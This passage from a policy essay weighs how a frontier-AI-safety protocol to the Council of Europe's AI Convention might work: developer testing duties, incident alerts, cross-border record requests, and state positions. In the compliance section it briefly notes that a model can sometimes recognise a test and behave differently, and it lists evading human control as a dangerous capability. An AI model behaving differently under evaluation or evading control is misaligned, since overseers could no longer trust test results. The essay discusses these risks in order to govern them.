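The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which called for the First Protocol in 2001, has been working on AI questions other than frontier safety. Its *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2025) asked for guidance on AI in migration management and encouraged all states to ratify the AI Convention. The news listed on the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page in October 2026 concerned workers, discrimination and education.

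### Proposals in print

In May 2024, the month the Council adopted the AI Convention, the Indian newspaper The Hindu published an article suggesting a protocol. Vajiram & Ravi's *Europe’s AI Convention*, a summary of the article for exam candidates, mentions a possible "Protocol on AI Risk" under the convention and gives the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms as a precedent. The precedent supports the legal form but doesn't establish what the protocol would require.

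*Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 paper by the think tank GPPi advising the EU, is only slightly more specific. It suggests that the AI Convention's Conference of the Parties could eventually adopt protocols to address gaps that new AI technologies expose. It also advises the EU to ratify the convention early so that the EU can help design the Conference. The EU ratified it five months later.

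The most detailed proposal is for a new worldwide parent treaty, separate from the AI Convention, with up to nine protocols. It comes from *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Three protocols would spread the benefits of AI, for example by giving poorer countries access to it. Four would address global risks: threats to public safety, concentrated power, extremely persuasive AI, and military use. The last two would deal with how humanity makes decisions about future AI, including AI that might be sentient.

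They would start with the protocol on public safety, because the possible harm is so large, it might come within a few years, and every country has an interest in avoiding it. A state that joined would have three main duties. It would have to prevent anyone under its control from developing or using AI that poses an unacceptable risk, enforce common standards, and co-operate with inspections of AI facilities. The restrictions would depend on the risk:

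| Risk to global public safety | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international rule |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards exist |

Governments would decide how much risk to tolerate, and scientists would assess how much each AI system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that other industries already make such decisions. Nuclear plants, for instance, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. When scientists disagreed about a system, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which would give developers a reason to improve the evidence.

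Five institutions would run the system: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, the joint laboratory, and a body to settle disputes. A core group of states could start before the rest of the world joined.

A few European states could not achieve much of this through a protocol to the AI Convention. They could agree to use a joint laboratory, but companies elsewhere would keep developing the same systems. The second tier is a better fit for a protocol. National authorities could issue the licences, and the standards could include outside safety evaluations and protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

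### A protocol of duties

The two designs below are original illustrations, not published proposals. Each applies the approach of one of the cybercrime protocols to frontier AI.

The first option follows the First Protocol. Each party would pass laws imposing certain duties on developers, and could opt out of imposing some of them when it joined.

| What developers would have to do | Could a party opt out? |
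|---|---|
| Test for listed dangerous capabilities before release | No |
| Let an independent evaluator repeat the main tests | No |
| Report serious incidents to a national authority | No |
| Protect model weights from theft | No |
| Test before wide use inside the company | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the test results | Yes |
| Get government approval before release | Yes |

The listed capabilities might include helping to make biological weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and evading human control. The duties would cover models that a company develops or offers in a party's territory, so an American company that sold its model in Canada would have to meet Canada's rules. Computing power could serve as a first filter, so that small developers would not have to prove their models harmless.

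Each opt-out deals with a likely objection. Companies may say that rules on internal use would slow their research. In the United States, they could argue that forcing them to publish test results violates the First Amendment. Some governments may be willing to require testing but not to decide which products a company can release.

A party that used all three opt-outs would have to make companies look for dangers, but could let them release a model after finding a danger in it. The drafters could prevent this by requiring every party to have the power to stop a release, but they would probably lose some members, which might include the ones that mattered most.

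Reservations would also matter more in a frontier-safety protocol than in the First Protocol. Norway's reservation narrowing the offence of genocide denial mostly affected Norwegian cases. If a country with several leading developers opted out of the requirement for government approval, people everywhere would be exposed to the models it failed to stop. One such reservation could therefore weaken the protocol more than ratifications by ten states with no developers would strengthen it.

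One remedy is to make reservations expire. Under the Council of Europe's 1999 criminal-law convention on corruption, a reservation lapses after three years unless the state renews it. With a similar rule, governments would have to reconsider their reservations regularly. This would suit AI better than the Budapest Convention's rule, which sets no deadline.

### A protocol of co-operation

The second design follows the Second Protocol. It would leave each state to decide what developers must do before release, and would help governments find out about dangers and warn one another.

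| Tool | Closest tool in the Second Protocol | What it would do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | Emergency disclosure (Article 9) | A national contact point warns the others about a serious incident or a newly found dangerous capability | 3 days after confirmation |
| Shared test results | Joint investigation teams (Article 12) | Government evaluators exchange methods and findings | Set by agreement |
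| Direct request | Direct orders (Article 7) | An evaluator asks a developer in another party's territory for specified records | 14 days |
| Enforced request | Orders the other state enforces (Article 8) | The developer's government orders it to answer | 30 days |

The time limits are only examples. They are shorter than the Second Protocol's because a developer may replace a model within months.

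The disputes over Article 7 suggest that a frontier-safety protocol should make a developer wait five days before answering a direct request, so that its own government can read a copy and object. The Second Protocol lets each state decide whether to require such a wait.

The records would also need protection. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack could help another attacker. An alert should therefore identify the model and the type of danger but leave out the prompts that produced it. Evaluators could use the records only to assess safety, and could not pass them to a rival company or a trade ministry. Nobody could use the protocol to demand model weights or customers' conversations.

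A party could opt out of direct requests, as it can under Article 7, but its own evaluators could not send them either. It would still have to take part in the alerts, because they are the least demanding tool and probably the most useful.

### From a test result to the developer's records

Suppose a government institute in state A tests a model that a company in state B released a month ago. Both states have joined the second kind of protocol, and neither has opted out of direct requests. The institute connects the model to a web-search tool and finds that the model can guide someone with no training in biology through steps that the institute's biologists consider dangerous. The company reported no such ability in its safety summary.

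There are at least three possible explanations. The company may have tested an earlier version, tested the model without web search, or seen the same result and judged it less serious. The right response depends on which explanation is correct, and the institute cannot tell from the model alone.

The institute repeats the test to confirm the result. Within three days, A's contact point alerts the other parties, and evaluators in two of them start testing the model themselves.

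On the same day as the alert, the institute sends the company a direct request and copies it to B's authority. It identifies the model version, describes the capability in general terms and asks for three things:

- the results of the company's own tests for this capability
- the model versions and tools it used in those tests
- a record of the safeguards at release and any later changes

B's authority has five days to object and does not. On the ninth day the company sends the records, which show that its testers had not given the model web search. The company adds a safeguard that blocks the dangerous answers. The institute runs its test again, finds that the safeguard works against its own prompts, and tells the other parties.

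The company might instead refuse on the fourteenth day because the records contain trade secrets. The institute would then ask B's authority to enforce the request. B would have 30 days to get the records, remove any irrelevant secrets and send the rest. The institute would wait up to 44 days from its first request, plus the time it took to prepare the second. If B refused on security grounds, it would have to tell A whether B was itself testing the model.

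Within 44 days, many more people may have used the model, and the company may have released its successor. The early alert would therefore probably do more to reduce the danger than the records, which would mainly help prevent the same mistake next time.

The protocol would not let A stop the company from offering the model in B. A could restrict the model at home if its own law allowed, and the evidence might persuade B to act. If the company had published the model's weights, neither government could recall the copies. Even then, the alert would give health authorities and companies that sell laboratory materials some time to prepare.

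If B had not joined, the institute could still test the model, warn the other parties and ask the company for the records, but the company could ignore the request. A company office in a third state that had joined might help, but only if that office possessed or controlled the records.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests American companies' models, largely through voluntary arrangements. These arrangements can work as well as the protocol would when a company co-operates. The protocol would help if a company stopped co-operating, or if the evaluator came from a country with less influence over the company.

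### What do the United States and China want?

The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so their positions matter most.

The United States signed the AI Convention in 2024, but GPPi considers ratification under the Trump administration "highly unlikely" and warns that other states may follow the US lead. The United States could not join a protocol without ratifying the convention, so it would probably stay out of either design until at least 2029.

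Congress is more active. In December 2026 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law yet, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Co-operation, since its evaluations would produce results to share |
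| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before release of an advanced model | Duties, including the optional one on approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Both, since evaluators could see records as well as test models |

Any of these laws would fill the gap in federal law that helped keep American negotiators from accepting an AI Convention that imposed duties on companies. The negotiators could then agree to a protocol that matched the new law.

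The president would still have to sign the bill, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they would need Republican votes to reach two-thirds. The Senate approved the Budapest Convention in 2006, almost five years after the United States signed it. American membership is therefore possible under a later president but cannot be part of a plan for the next two years.

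China could not easily join even if it wanted to. It has no seat or observer status in the Council of Europe and did not take part in negotiating the AI Convention. It would need an invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party, and would have to accept the convention's duties on human rights and democracy. It has shown more interest in other institutions, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted in 2024 that it supported a UN-led process to create an international AI body.

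The United States and China have begun to discuss AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that President Trump described agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

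The incident channel is the best evidence for the second design. It suggests even rivals may agree to warn each other about AI when they are not ready to agree on rules for developers. It also shows they can do so without a European treaty. The United States may prefer a private channel, where it chooses what to disclose and to whom, to a duty to alert every party.

### Which other governments might join?

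Canada is among the most promising candidates to accept such a protocol. In April 2026 its representative told CDNET about efforts to speed up ratification of the AI Convention, according to the Council of Europe. Canada also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026.

The Paris Call overlaps with both designs. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

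A protocol could turn those promises into duties. But signatories that agreed to a voluntary text might not accept a binding one, and the words "where appropriate" let each of them decide what it has promised. Meyer (2024) observed in *The first international treaty on AI governance* that governments had mostly responded to AI with non-binding codes and principles, a pattern the Paris Call continues.

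France would probably act through the EU, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The first design would therefore add little to EU law, unless the protocol also regulated companies' internal use of models.

The EU would gain more from the second design, since a shared law within Europe does not give its officials access to records or test results held outside Europe. It might also benefit from the first design if other countries agreed to recognise its tests. The Commission would check either text for conflicts with the AI Act, as it did when it negotiated the convention.

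Britain has signed the AI Convention, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the plan as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

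Both designs centre on disclosure and independent checks. But the G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain has a reason to propose broad principles first. Burnham has also indicated that the principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Without that bill, Britain may lack the power to make a developer answer a foreign request. Britain could join the alerts and share its institute's results much sooner.

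The Compact could therefore help a protocol or replace it. The Council of Europe could use the G20's definition of a serious incident if the G20 agreed on one. But if leaders presented the Compact as the solution, few governments would want to negotiate another text immediately afterwards.

Switzerland has no leading AI developer but is well placed to propose a protocol. A Swiss official is vice-chair of CDNET, and Switzerland is due to host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Participants at a September 2026 conference in Zurich discussed how Switzerland could implement and ratify the AI Convention, as the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports.

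### Would it be useful without the United States and China?

The absence of both countries is a serious objection to the first design. Canada, Britain and the EU could regulate models that companies offer in their markets, but a company could release a model elsewhere first. Someone there could then use the untested model to attack computers in other countries, or to make a disease that spread to all of them.

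Market access would give the parties some influence. A company that wanted European customers would have to test its model, and might find it simpler to run the same tests for every market. That influence would depend on how much the company needed those customers, and would not apply to models it used only internally.

The second design would work better with a small group. If three countries test American models separately, each may find a different danger and miss the others. Sharing results would help all three even if the United States never joined, as long as they could get access to the models. The alerts and shared results would be useful from the start, but direct requests would mostly reach smaller developers because the three countries could not compel the American companies to provide their records.

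Companies can also take part before their governments do. An American developer, for example, could voluntarily agree to answer direct requests. The Council of Europe (2026) signed a co-operation agreement with Microsoft in October to promote human rights in the age of AI. The agreement shows that the Council can work with a large American company, although co-operating on human rights involves much less than giving foreign evaluators confidential test records.

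Supporters can also reply that a small group could write a text for others to join later. This would save time if a new American administration wanted an agreement quickly. But the United States helped shape the AI Convention during its negotiation, and might not accept a protocol that others had written. The original members would then have to reopen the text or do without the country they most wanted to include.

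### Can governments use security as an excuse?

A frontier-safety protocol would deal largely with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Governments are especially likely to classify information about the first two, so a state could join, receive other parties' alerts, and refuse on security grounds to share its own most important findings.

A protocol could drop the AI Convention's national security exemption, but the EU governments that insisted on it would probably ask for it again. GPPi notes that this exemption and the flexible rules on companies leave gaps in the convention's coverage of some of the uses of AI that most affect human rights.

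The drafters could limit the problem without requiring states to reveal secrets. They could require a party that withheld a test result to say whether the model posed a serious danger and whether the party had acted. That would be enough for other governments to examine the model themselves. It would also deter some unjustified refusals, because a government would have to take responsibility for saying there was no serious danger.

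Neither design could cover a model that a company developed entirely for an army, because defence is outside the Council's remit.

### Can a treaty keep up?

The Second Protocol is still not in force nine and a half years after the T-CY commissioned it. A frontier-safety protocol begun in January 2027 and moving at the same speed would still not bind anyone in mid-2036. The AI Convention has moved faster, but it is also not in force more than four and a half years after its drafters first met.

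The main text of a frontier-safety protocol could require developers to test for listed capabilities, and an annex could contain the list, the tests and any computing threshold. The parties could change the annex by tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea uses this method so that dozens of parliaments do not have to approve each change to its technical rules.

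That helps only after the protocol is in force. To start earlier, states could agree to apply parts of it provisionally, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. Countries applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for almost half a century.

Provisional application would suit the second design better, because evaluators could start exchanging alerts and some test results with little or no new law. Direct and enforced requests would have to wait for legislation. The first design places almost every duty on companies, so a state would have to change its law before the protocol had much effect.

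Even the fastest version of the protocol would probably take two or three years to negotiate. Models may change greatly in that time, so drafters should avoid rules that assume a particular kind of model or training method. They should also expect governments to need emergency arrangements before the protocol is ready.

### How would anyone check compliance?

A government may pass the right law but fail to enforce it, and a company may leave a bad result out of the records it sends. Test results can also mislead, because evaluators may not find the prompt that reveals a dangerous capability, and a model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

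Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their proposal. Enforcing their system could require governments to measure computing use worldwide, and many of the necessary technologies were not ready in 2024. They also call for better ways to detect dangerous capabilities and question whether anyone can provide enough assurance about an unprecedented technology.

The AI Convention offers little help so far. Its parties will have to report on what they have done, but GPPi points out that it does not define a process for independent monitoring. The Conference of the Parties will have to design one. Early members could make it stricter, but that might discourage others from joining.

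Independent testing is the main check in both designs. If one institute reports a dangerous capability, others can try to reproduce it, and a developer that has concealed a known danger risks exposure. This works only for models that evaluators can use, and neither design provides inspectors who could look for a model that a company has not disclosed.

This weakness harms the first design more, because its parties accept costs for their own companies on the assumption that others will do the same. If they suspect cheating, they may stop enforcing the rules. A false or missing alert also harms the second design, but the other parties can still use the results they have.

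### Would a separate treaty be better?

A new treaty could include China from the beginning, cover military AI and leave out the human-rights duties that make the Council of Europe's convention difficult for some governments. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a broader, global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The framework need not be a treaty. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had already proposed a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" through the UN, as one of six results of a process lasting several years. But a separate treaty would need its own institutions and funding, and its negotiators would first have to settle basic questions on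 which the AI Convention's signatories already have an agreed text. Villalobos and Maas found that very few proposals for governing AI had discussed how to design a treaty. The UN is the better choice if an agreement is worthless without both the United States and China, as it might be for a ban on the most dangerous systems. For alerts and shared test results, a small group could start through the Council of Europe and later offer its methods to the UN.
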